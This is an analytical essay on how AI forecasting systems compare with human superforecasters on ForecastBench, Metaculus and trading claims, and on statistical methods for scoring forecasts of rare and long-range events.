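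FRI tested whether each system's overall score differed from the superforecasters' by more than chance would explain. For Cassi, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four tests use the same human panel, so if the panel was lucky or unlucky in 2024, the results are all off in the same direction.

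A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equal, since a small or noisy sample can also produce one. FRI says its results fit parity better than AI superiority. The superforecaster median was still in the top row of the table FRI posted with its announcement. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces that table.

On market questions alone, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters, which FRI presented as a first for any AI system. By Dominus's figures, Cassi beat the market price by an average of 0.0220 in Brier score and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, but this lead of 0.0047 is uncertain. The two answered different questions, so the difference carries the sampling error of both. Judging by the width of their separate intervals, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a superforecaster lead of about 0.020 to a Cassi lead of about 0.029. A superforecaster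 lead of about 0.020 would match the one they held over GPT-4.5 in October 2025.

The evidence is stronger on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on FRI's preliminary leaderboard. The top three were from the company Torchcast. An entry appears on that leaderboard once 225 of its dataset questions have settled, typically about ten days after submission, so the early rankings are based on forecasts of about a week ahead. FRI's own analysis suggests that the rankings hold up as more questions settle, and FRI expects many of the 17 to stay above the superforecasters on these questions.

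### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it would lose business if customers decided a cheap AI system was just as good. It replied to FRI eight days later, objecting that the human baseline was old and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams outperformed individuals. FRI compares AI with the panel's median forecast. Taking the median cancels out some individual errors, but it doesn't let the other members use a fact that only one of them has found.

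Good Judgment also disputes that market questions test judgment about novel events. Two of FRI's examples are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can settle these from sports and climate databases. Good Judgment's clients more often ask about new risks with little data. The company says language models haven't matched its superforecasters on client work, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

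To address the ageing baseline, FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values. Good Judgment expects the new baseline to age too, because AI systems will keep improving after the humans have answered. Results on market questions will also be slow to arrive if the new round is like the one in 2024. On 19 November, Alexander was still citing the July post as the evidence from ForecastBench.

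The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices ForecastBench gave it. FRI's scoring partly addresses this because, according to Dominus, FRI designed it so that forecasters could rank above the market only by outperforming it. FRI also has a leaderboard for models that don't see the market price, but plans to retire it.

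The superforecasters also saw market prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Copying the price could therefore have helped both sides, so the comparison on market questions mostly measures which side improved on it.

Good Judgment prefers a test by the Financial Times, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward. The AI matched the market but didn't beat it, and according to its written reasoning for the April 2026 decision, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast was for a time below 90%.

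This is a fair illustration of an AI following the market, but it is little evidence of relative accuracy. The Federal Reserve decides on rates eight times a year, so the test had at most about fourteen decisions. In September 2025, a forecaster at 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with the superforecasters' perfect score of zero. A single wrong forecast of 100% would score 1, about 150 times that difference.

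### Entrants against the market price

In Dominus's August reanalysis, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price and none reliably beat it. This is consistent with FRI's finding, because an AI system and the superforecasters can be equally accurate without either reliably beating the market.

The test compared the 442 with the price from the due date, which was ten days newer than the price they were shown. Dominus describes them as having done worse than the older price, but the test didn't measure that. An entrant that copied the older price would have scored about 0.008 worse than the newer one, and over some 3,000 questions that could be enough to count as significantly worse. Entrants therefore get no credit until they make up for ten days of news, which a system with live search may be able to do.

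Dominus also compared entrants with the older price. On 10 August, someone who had copied that price would have scored about 70.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no better than someone copying the price would have. The other 69 scored higher, some of them probably through luck.

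The clearest evidence of how much the price helps comes from FRI's simplest models, which FRI runs twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. They scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 earned by always forecasting 50%. Repeating the price would have scored higher than 68.1, so on average the models' changes to the price made the forecast worse. These models have no search or elaborate scaffold, so the result doesn't apply to systems like Cassi.

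It is harder to tell whether the leading systems copy the market price. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions, and another, blue-turtle, on 58%. But many market prices are close to 0% or 100%. If the price of an unlikely event is 1%, a good forecaster who has never seen that price may also say 1%. Dominus accepts that a forecast's closeness to the price doesn't show how the system reached it.

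### Ten Pros against ten bots

Metaculus avoids an outdated baseline because its Pros answer new questions each season. It combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another, mostly by taking each group's median forecast, and compares the teams using the head-to-head score. A negative score means the bots gave the actual outcome less probability than the Pros did. Metaculus has published six of these comparisons.

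| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6.0 |

The summer interval is an estimate from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for that season.

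In Q2 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%. That change is about four standard errors, far too large to be luck, but the bots' apparent decline during the first four seasons could easily have been luck. Wilson notes that their true score might have been −15 throughout those four seasons.

The summer result doesn't show that the gap has narrowed further. The change from spring has a p-value of 0.784, and the summer interval is wider than the spring one, ranging from a Pro lead of six points to a bot lead of about the same size.

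Good Judgment's reply to FRI cited Metaculus's Pros as still leading "by a large margin." Metaculus wrote that description in *FutureEval* (2026), before it had the spring results. Those results, which it published in September, no longer showed a large margin.

The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions in spring. If each side had an even chance of winning each question, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But the number of wins is a poor measure of accuracy because it ignores the size of each win. If an event has a 95% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 99% will usually beat one who says 95%, but will have the worse expected score. Many of the bots' wins were larger than the Pros', so the two sides' average scores were close.

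In spring, the bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on numeric ones. There were only nine multiple-choice questions and 27 numeric ones, so these differences could be luck. A year earlier, the bots had trailed by at least 14 points on all three types.

### Why the bots improved

Better models explain part of the improvement. In spring, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, with the same prompt. All eight did better at the higher setting. If the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, that would happen by chance once in 256 tries, but the pairs weren't fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. Against the other in-house bots, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one.

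Scaffolds have improved as well. Metaculus's best simple bot won the bot tournament in Q1 2025 and came second of 96 in Q2. It fell to 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, even though Metaculus kept giving it newer models. Outside developers were evidently getting better forecasts from similar models. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in spring, so building a good scaffold doesn't seem to require a large company.

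It isn't clear which features of a scaffold matter. Metaculus surveyed bot makers and compared 33 features with performance. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast correlated most strongly with performance (0.42), but no correlation was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Eleven bots that used the same model with different search setups also had similar scores.

De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI's advantage is in research. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI system can do in half an hour what would take de Neufville a week. To answer one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's files, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. De Neufville also says that AI systems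 can't read some web pages that people can, and that they sometimes misapply probability or rely too much on their own reasoning.

### Why individual Pros still beat every bot

Metaculus also ranks all the Pros and bots individually. In spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places. In summer, they took six, including the first four, even though the Pro and bot teams were almost level that season.

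One reason is that a team of bots forecasts better than its members do individually. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Taking the median reduces the effect of one bot's bad forecast, and that benefit is lost when bots are ranked individually. But pooling works only among good forecasters. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

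The Pros had some of the benefit of a team even when ranked as individuals. In the spring tournament, they could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question in the comments, while each bot worked without seeing the others' forecasts. A Pro who found a decisive document could share it with the other nine. Assuming the summer rules were the same, the individual ranking compares bots working alone with people who could confer.

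The ranking also uses total scores, so a bot is at a disadvantage whenever it leaves a question unanswered. In spring, Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 shared questions and came 15th. Its average of 23.2 points would have put it fifth, ahead of six Pros, although luck has more effect on an average taken over fewer questions.

Chance could also explain some of the Pros' success. If the ten Pros and the ten best bots were equally good and their results were independent, Pros would take the first four places about 4% of the time. The Pros conferred, so their scores probably rise and fall together, which would make that result more likely. The summer ranking is therefore only modest evidence that the best individual Pros are still ahead of the best individual bots.

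### The Metaculus Cup and other live contests

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and ranks people and bots together. In summer 2025, Mantic's bot came eighth of 549, the first time a bot had reached the top ten. Preseen's bot came third in spring 2026. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. The Cup was still under way, so these standings don't establish who won. Laertes had also been one of the ten bots on Metaculus's team in spring.

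A win in the Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros, because the Cup has only about sixty questions and most entrants are amateurs. Entrants also earn points for forecasting early and keeping a forecast in place, which is easier for a program than for someone with a job. De Neufville has an interest in Preseen's success, but still says these results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

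A large field can make a bot's rank look better than it is. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's simple bots ranked 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. But only 54 forecasters had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among these more serious competitors, slightly below the middle.

Other live tests don't include a panel of top human forecasters. FutureX and Prophet Arena ask models about events that haven't happened yet. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches and compared them with a bookmaker. Before each match, the models searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual $100 bet. Afterwards, they learned only the final score and wrote a reflection on it.

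A bookmaker's odds are a demanding standard, but 104 matches are too few to detect small differences in accuracy. Betting results are also noisier than probability scores because they depend on which bets a model placed and on the bookmaker's margin, so a model could match the bookmaker's accuracy and still lose money.

### What trading profits prove

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one startup founder claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months with an AI system. Another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. The essayist believes both claims but notes that the second result could be luck. Both founders were reporting their own results and have a product to promote.

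The Kalshi trader turned $35 into $2 million, multiplying the stake by about 57,000. A trader with no advantage would have at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this, whatever their strategy. If every price were fair, a trader's expected wealth would stay the same whatever they bet on, so their chance of multiplying a stake by K could be at most 1/K. A higher chance would make their expected wealth larger than the stake.

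That would be very strong evidence if someone had picked this account in advance and checked that no other money went into it. But people hear about such accounts because they succeeded. If 500,000 traders each gambled $35 in the riskiest possible way, we could expect up to nine of them to reach $2 million by luck.

The stock-market claim is much easier to explain by luck. If the gap between such a portfolio and the market typically varies by 20 percentage points a year, a manager with no skill would beat the market by at least 25 points in about one year out of ten.

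A program can also have a real trading advantage without making better forecasts. It can react to news faster than people, buy on one site and sell on another when their prices differ, or exploit a question's literal wording. These skills don't show that the program would give a better probability than a superforecaster for an event next year.

A system's profits and forecasting score can also give different impressions of its skill, even when both are accurate. ForecastBench entrants have to answer every question or take a default of 50%, while a trader can bet only in markets where the price looks wrong. A system could do worse than the market on average, as most of Dominus's 527 entries did, and still make money on a few well-chosen bets. A full list of a system's probabilities would be much better evidence than its profits for comparing it with human forecasters.

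### A prediction that AI won't pull ahead

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They reasoned that chance limits how well anyone can forecast such events, and that skilled people may already be close to the limit.

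The results so far are consistent with this prediction. The bots caught up with the Pros very quickly but haven't clearly passed them, and FRI's results are also more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Alexander goes further in the November essay, stating that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans. There is good evidence that they equal the best humans, but the evidence that they beat them comes mainly from the Cup and from Cassi's uncertain lead on market questions.

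These tests could easily miss a small AI lead, though. Going by the spread of scores in spring and summer 2026, the bots' true lead would have to be five to nine points to have an 80% chance of being detected in one season. Detecting a three-point lead would take three to nine seasons, or one to three years at the current pace. Even then, people could disagree about whether giving the actual outcome 3% more probability counts as meaningfully outperforming humans.

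The tests also cover more than geopolitics. The Metaculus questions include petrol prices, company results and sports, where fast research may help more than it does with elections. Bots could therefore lead across all questions combined even if the prediction about geopolitics is correct.

The bigger difficulty is that human forecasters now use AI too. De Neufville says that top forecasters use it to find information and supplement their analysis, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them. A team that can see a strong bot's forecast can at least match it by copying, so it might never fall clearly behind, however good the bots become. Metaculus could measure the effect of AI use by randomly choosing some Pros to work without AI on each question and comparing both groups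 with the bots.

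## Judging forecasts of rare events

Bots and Pros now have similar records on ordinary questions. Those records contain very little evidence about forecasts of 1% or less, because at that level even a tenfold difference between forecasts barely changes a score.

### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and the true probability is 1%. The second forecaster's Brier score is worse by an average of (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 per question. That is less than a hundredth of the 0.010 lead that takes about 330 questions to detect. FutureSearch acknowledges this weakness in its benchmark, where the Brier score hardly distinguishes a 3% forecast from a 0.3% one.

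The log score separates the two forecasters better. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a lead of one nat means that the outcomes favour a forecaster by about 2.7 to 1. The expected lead per question is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats.

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to about 3 nats, so reaching them takes about 210 independent questions on average. If 0.1% is right instead, the lead grows by only 0.0067 nats per question, and reaching the same odds takes about 445 questions.

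Those averages hide how much depends on one or two events. The table shows what could happen over 213 questions if 1% is right.

| Disasters | Chance of this result | What the outcomes favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.1%, by 7 to 1 |
| One | 25% | 1%, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Two | 27% | 1%, by 15 to 1 |
| Three or more | 36% | 1%, by at least 149 to 1 |

More than a third of the time, then, a record of this length would favour the wrong forecaster or leave the matter almost open.

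Mistakes in resolving questions make forecasts of rare events harder to judge. An expert checked 100 questions for FutureSearch and found that the automated resolver had recorded one false Yes. If a resolver recorded 1% of all No answers as Yes, events with a 0.1% chance would seem to happen 1.1% of the time, and a forecaster who said 1% would outscore one who correctly said 0.1%. Paleka and colleagues show that when the error rate is constant, forecasters can improve their log scores by keeping their probabilities away from 0% and 100%, whatever they believe. Someone testing very small probabilities should at least check every Yes by hand, which is feasible because there will be few.

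### The forecaster's dilemma

An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and a court later convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to introduce the general problem that if evaluators grade forecasts only when a disaster has happened, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time.

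Imagine 900 sound banks, each with a 1% chance of failing this year, and 100 shaky banks, each with a 20% chance. Fay gives exactly those probabilities. Gus knows nothing about banks and gives every one a 60% chance. As expected, nine sound banks and twenty shaky ones fail.

| Forecaster | Brier score on the 29 failures | Brier score on all 1,000 banks |
|---|---|---|
| Fay | 0.746 | 0.025 |
| Gus | 0.160 | 0.354 |

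Lower is better, so a newspaper that looked only at the failures would call Gus a prophet.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible forecasts, and an "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations to each. The extremist's average error was about four times as large overall (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). Lerch and colleagues also compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The most accurate model lost its lead when they counted only the most extreme tenth of quarters. On that measure, all four models appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

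*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that any sorting by outcome biases the evaluation, even when the forecasts are well calibrated, so grading the disasters and the quiet cases separately doesn't help. Sorting by forecast avoids this bias. For example, an evaluator can take all the banks to which Fay gave a 20% chance of failure and count how many failed. The dilemma matters less for events that are easy to predict, because a good forecaster will have given most of them a high probability.

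### Scores that emphasise extreme outcomes

An evaluator who cares most about disasters might count each missed disaster ten times. This makes the score improper. Someone who believes a disaster has a 1% chance would get the best expected score by reporting

(10 × 0.01) / (10 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 9%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, want forecasters to report honest probabilities and policymakers to decide how much caution those probabilities justify. They disagree with people who would welcome overestimates because underestimating a threat to humanity is worse. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should explain to them why smaller risks matter, since forecasters who inflated the numbers would lose their credibility.

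For numeric questions there is a weighted score that stays proper, a version of the continuous ranked probability score that gives some thresholds more weight than others:

∫ w(y) (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy.

An evaluator of pandemic forecasts could set the weight w to 1 for thresholds above a million deaths and to 0 for those below. The evaluator then grades each forecaster every year, including years when nobody dies, on the probability they gave of passing each threshold above a million. Forecasters still expect their best score when they report what they believe, because the evaluator fixes the weights before knowing the outcome. In the simulation, the extremist again came clearly last under this kind of score.

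Weighting doesn't add evidence about extreme events, though. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution in which extreme values were fairly common, then compared a forecast that partly allowed for those values with one that didn't. As they raised the threshold, their tests more often favored the worse forecast. If no outcome passes the threshold, the forecaster who gave extremes the smallest probability always gets the best weighted score. In their simulations, weighted scores did not consistently beat ordinary ones. Part of the reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that when one of two forecasts is exactly right, no test is better at identifying it than one based on the total difference in ordinary log scores.

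### Finding more evidence

The most direct remedy is to pool hundreds of unlikely events of different kinds, such as coups, bank failures and dam collapses. This assumes that the events are largely independent and that someone who handles small probabilities well in one field does so in another. Judging the pool by calibration alone can also penalise the better forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave with 100 cardinals. Giving each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A better forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else 0.5%. If one of the five wins, this forecaster looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the 10% forecasts came true. The log score, however, rewards this forecaster for giving the winner ten times the probability that the uniform forecast did.

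A second approach, which programmers can use very effectively, is to score forecasts of the steps that lead to a disaster. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model will produce a rare output by splitting that small probability into a chain of larger ones. A program keeps the cases that pass one level, generates more like them, and measures how many pass the next. Six steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a million, which the program can estimate without waiting for the event itself.

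Nobody can rerun history in this way, so evaluators have to use whatever precursors occur. Karger and colleagues describe why precursors are hard to choose. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would be a very informative warning of nuclear extinction, but they put its chance below 0.001%. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely, at 1% to 10%, but would barely change the risk.

Forecasts of the events that might lead to a catastrophe also don't test the last step, from those events to the catastrophe itself. Suppose two people agree on a 10% chance that an AI system escapes its developers' control, but one thinks that one escape in ten would end in catastrophe and the other thinks one in a hundred. Their forecasts of catastrophe by this route are 1% and 0.1%, but their records on escapes will be identical. A near miss wouldn't settle the disagreement, because an escape that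 ends harmlessly could mean that the danger is close or that the safeguards work.

### Asking how large an event could be

A yes-or-no question about a disaster also leaves out its size. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, argue that skill at forecasting whether something will pass a threshold K is no guide to the harm beyond it. If P(x) is the chance of more than x deaths, the expected deaths from events larger than K are

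K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upward.

For a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills more than 10,000 people, the first term is 100 expected deaths (1% of 10,000). If P(x) falls in proportion to 1/x³, the second term adds only 50. If it falls as 1/x^1.1, the second term adds 1,000. If it falls as 1/x or more slowly, the sum is infinite unless deaths are capped, for example at the world's population. Taleb and colleagues place both pandemics and wars in this last group.

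The remedy is to ask forecasters for a whole distribution. Karger and colleagues propose letting them name the death toll that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, then the toll that has a 0.1% chance, and so on. Smaller events can then provide evidence about larger ones if the same pattern holds at sizes nobody has seen. Taleb's objection has less force for human extinction because its size is fixed by definition, and the difficulty there is estimating the probability.

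### Percentages, odds and comparisons

The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. The organisers of a 2022 tournament on existential risks also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they gave the same sample examples of low probabilities and asked for odds, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million.

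The examples may have pulled people toward tiny numbers, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better. But a drop that large suggests many respondents had no settled belief to report. A forum comment, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, proposes using "1-in-x" formats and comparative judgments, and giving more weight to people who handle small probabilities well. For example, forecasters might judge whether a disaster is more or less likely than drawing a particular card from a shuffled deck. Such comparisons assume people can rank remote dangers more reliably than they can put numbers on them. Evaluators could test that by randomly assigning formats to forecasters and asking about a pool of unlikely events whose outcomes will soon be known.

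### Calibration at the low end

Most of the evidence about people comes from betting, where unlikely outcomes tend to be overpriced. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a study of more than 20,000 horse races in which bettors overestimated small chances of winning.

On prediction markets, the size of this bias depends on how the results are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied Polymarket shares bought for less than 10 cents. Buyers who held to the end lost 6.3% when every contract had equal weight. For a share costing 5 cents, that would imply the event had a 4.7% chance. The loss was 19% when every dollar had equal weight, although the 95% interval includes zero. Buyers gained 4.1% when related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, were grouped and each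 group had equal weight. Buyers of unlikely outcomes lost money in politics and cryptocurrency, but not in sports.

Market prices seem to exaggerate small chances more when the outcome is far off. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) estimates the power to which a market's odds should be raised to correct them. For political contracts on Kalshi more than a month before closing, it was 1.73. A 5% price means odds of 19 to 1 against, and 19 to the power of 1.73 is about 163, so the real chance would be about 0.6%. This is only a rough illustration, because it leaves out the second part of Le's correction and sits at the very edge of the data, which exclude prices below 5 cents. Kalshi prices can't go below 1 cent, so they can't represent a 0.1% chance.

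Apparently, no one has published a test of how well language models are calibrated below 5%. FutureSearch plans to add more questions about small probabilities to its benchmark, but it will need a lot of them. If a perfectly calibrated model gave a 1% chance to each of 1,000 independent events, about ten would happen, but any number from four to 17 would be unsurprising. Testing 0.1% forecasts with the same relative precision would take 10,000 events.

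### A 1% or a 10% chance of AI catastrophe

Suppose two forecasters with equally good records give a 1% and a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050. If no catastrophe happens, the result favours the first forecaster by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. With a series of similar, independent questions, it would take about 42 to favour the right forecaster by 20 to 1 if the 1% forecasts were right, and about 21 if the 10% forecasts were. Those numbers aren't large, but there is only one such question, and the two could forecast petrol prices and elections equally well whichever of them is right about AI.

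*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) explains that the original superforecasting tournaments used events that question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance. Even though they built the case for superforecasting, Tetlock and his colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to shrink toward zero as events get rarer, and nobody had yet tested where that happens. In the existential-risk tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists were more worried about AI than superforecasters were, and four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Only 38 questions had settled, so the analysis could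 have missed a modest correlation, but so far the accurate forecasters don't clearly favour either side.

The habits that win ordinary tournaments may also mislead forecasters about rare events. Expecting the status quo to continue earns points on most questions but would fail on an unprecedented event. In the same tournament, always predicting no change did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many of the unlikely events didn't happen.

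Tetlock and colleagues answer that society can't prepare for every conceivable disaster, so it has to judge which are likelier and might as well do that carefully. They ask what a US president would have done differently in 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. In their illustration of how much skill might help, superforecasters who warn of half the events that happen also give false alarms for 16% of those that don't, compared with 31% for regular forecasters. If that skill carried over to events with a 1% chance, about one in 33 of the superforecasters' warnings would be correct, compared with one in 62 for regular forecasters. That would be a useful gain, although nearly all the warnings would still be false.

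A pooled record of unlikely events could also show that a forecaster generally exaggerates risks. If someone's 10% forecasts about wars, epidemics and industrial accidents came true only 1% of the time, it would be reasonable to discount their 10% forecast of an AI catastrophe. A good general record probably justifies some extra trust in a forecaster, but not enough to dismiss a tenfold higher estimate from someone equally accurate. If one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 10%, weighting them equally gives 5.5%. Giving the 1% forecast nine times as much weight still gives 1.9%, almost double the lower estimate.

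## Questions that will not settle for decades

A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 can't resolve as No until 2050. If forecasters give a probability for each year, evaluators can start scoring sooner, but accuracy in the early years may be weak evidence of accuracy in the later ones.

### Scoring a timeline before the event arrives

Suppose that at the start of 2022 three people forecast when AI would reach a certain milestone, and by the end of 2025 AI hadn't reached it. The table gives their probabilities that AI would reach it by the end of each year.

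| Forecaster | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2050 | Average Brier score so far | Log score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5% | 12% | 20% | 30% | 90% | 0.037 | −0.36 |
| Jon | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 60% | 0.001 | −0.05 |
| Kit | 5% | 12% | 20% | 30% | 35% | 0.037 | −0.36 |

The Brier column averages the squared errors of the four forecasts that have come due. For the log score, let F(c) be the forecast probability that the milestone arrives by the scoring date c. If it hasn't arrived, the score is ln(1 − F(c)), so Ines gets ln 0.70. If it has, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the year it arrived. Medical statisticians use the same rule for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that the rule is proper if the scoring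 date is unrelated to when the event happens.

They also show that a popular alternative, the survival-CRPS, is not proper. It adds up squared errors over time, stopping at the scoring date if the event hasn't happened but continuing past it if it has. Forecasters can avoid the later penalties by claiming the event is certain to happen by the scoring date. In one example, where lower scores are better, a false forecast scored 1.65 and the true one 3.88. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by stopping at the scoring date in both cases.

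The four yearly Brier scores count as only one piece of evidence, because they all reflect the same fact, that the milestone didn't arrive by 2025. That fact favours Jon over Ines by 0.95 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1, and doesn't separate Ines from Kit. Given that the milestone didn't arrive by 2025, Ines's curve implies an 86% chance that it will by 2050, because (0.90 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.86. Kit's curve implies 7%.

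In 1997, Philip Tetlock asked 34 people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the forecasts that had come due by 2022. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had given an average probability of 11% for the first 25 years, and the others 18%. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in that time, which favours the specialists by only about 1.1 to 1, because they had given that outcome 89% and the others 82%.

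For the full century, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%. Taken at face value, those averages imply a 33% chance of nuclear use between 2022 and 2097 for the specialists and 29% for the others. The specialists, who have the better score so far, were if anything slightly more worried about the remaining years. With only eleven specialists, that difference could easily be due to chance.

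Forecasters can also lower their probability for next year each time a year passes without the event. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains a rule of this kind for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. In its simplest form, a 1 in N chance of success in the first year of research becomes 1 in (N + n) after n years of failure. After 70 years of failure, a starting chance of 1 in 10 falls to 1 in 80, but 1 in 300 falls only to 1 in 370. The result depends heavily on the starting chance, which is a subjective choice.

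### Predicting what another panel will say

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose scoring forecasters against each other instead of waiting for the outcome. The organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks both teams the same question. Each person's prize then depends on

(own forecast − median forecast of the other team)²,

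with a larger prize for a smaller number. The organiser can score a forecast about the year 2100 as soon as both teams have answered.

Forecasters who expect the other team to research the question carefully should do the same, because the truth is the best guide to that team's answer. But other strategies can also succeed. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, only 500 million can win.

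In the main test, a randomised experiment in June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win $100 for accuracy, and another, the reciprocal group, for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group won prizes by lottery. The median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal group.

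This is good evidence that people forecast about as well when paid to match a skilled panel as when paid for accuracy, but it doesn't show that the panel would be right about events decades away. Suppose a panel gives a 2% chance to an event in 2100, and one forecaster has good reasons to believe the chance is 10%. That forecaster would receive a penalty of (0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.0064 for reporting 10% and no penalty for reporting 2%.

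Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to address the problem of private information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. Large teams don't help with mistakes that everyone shares. Language models would be especially prone to these, since two teams running the same model would tend to agree even when it was wrong.

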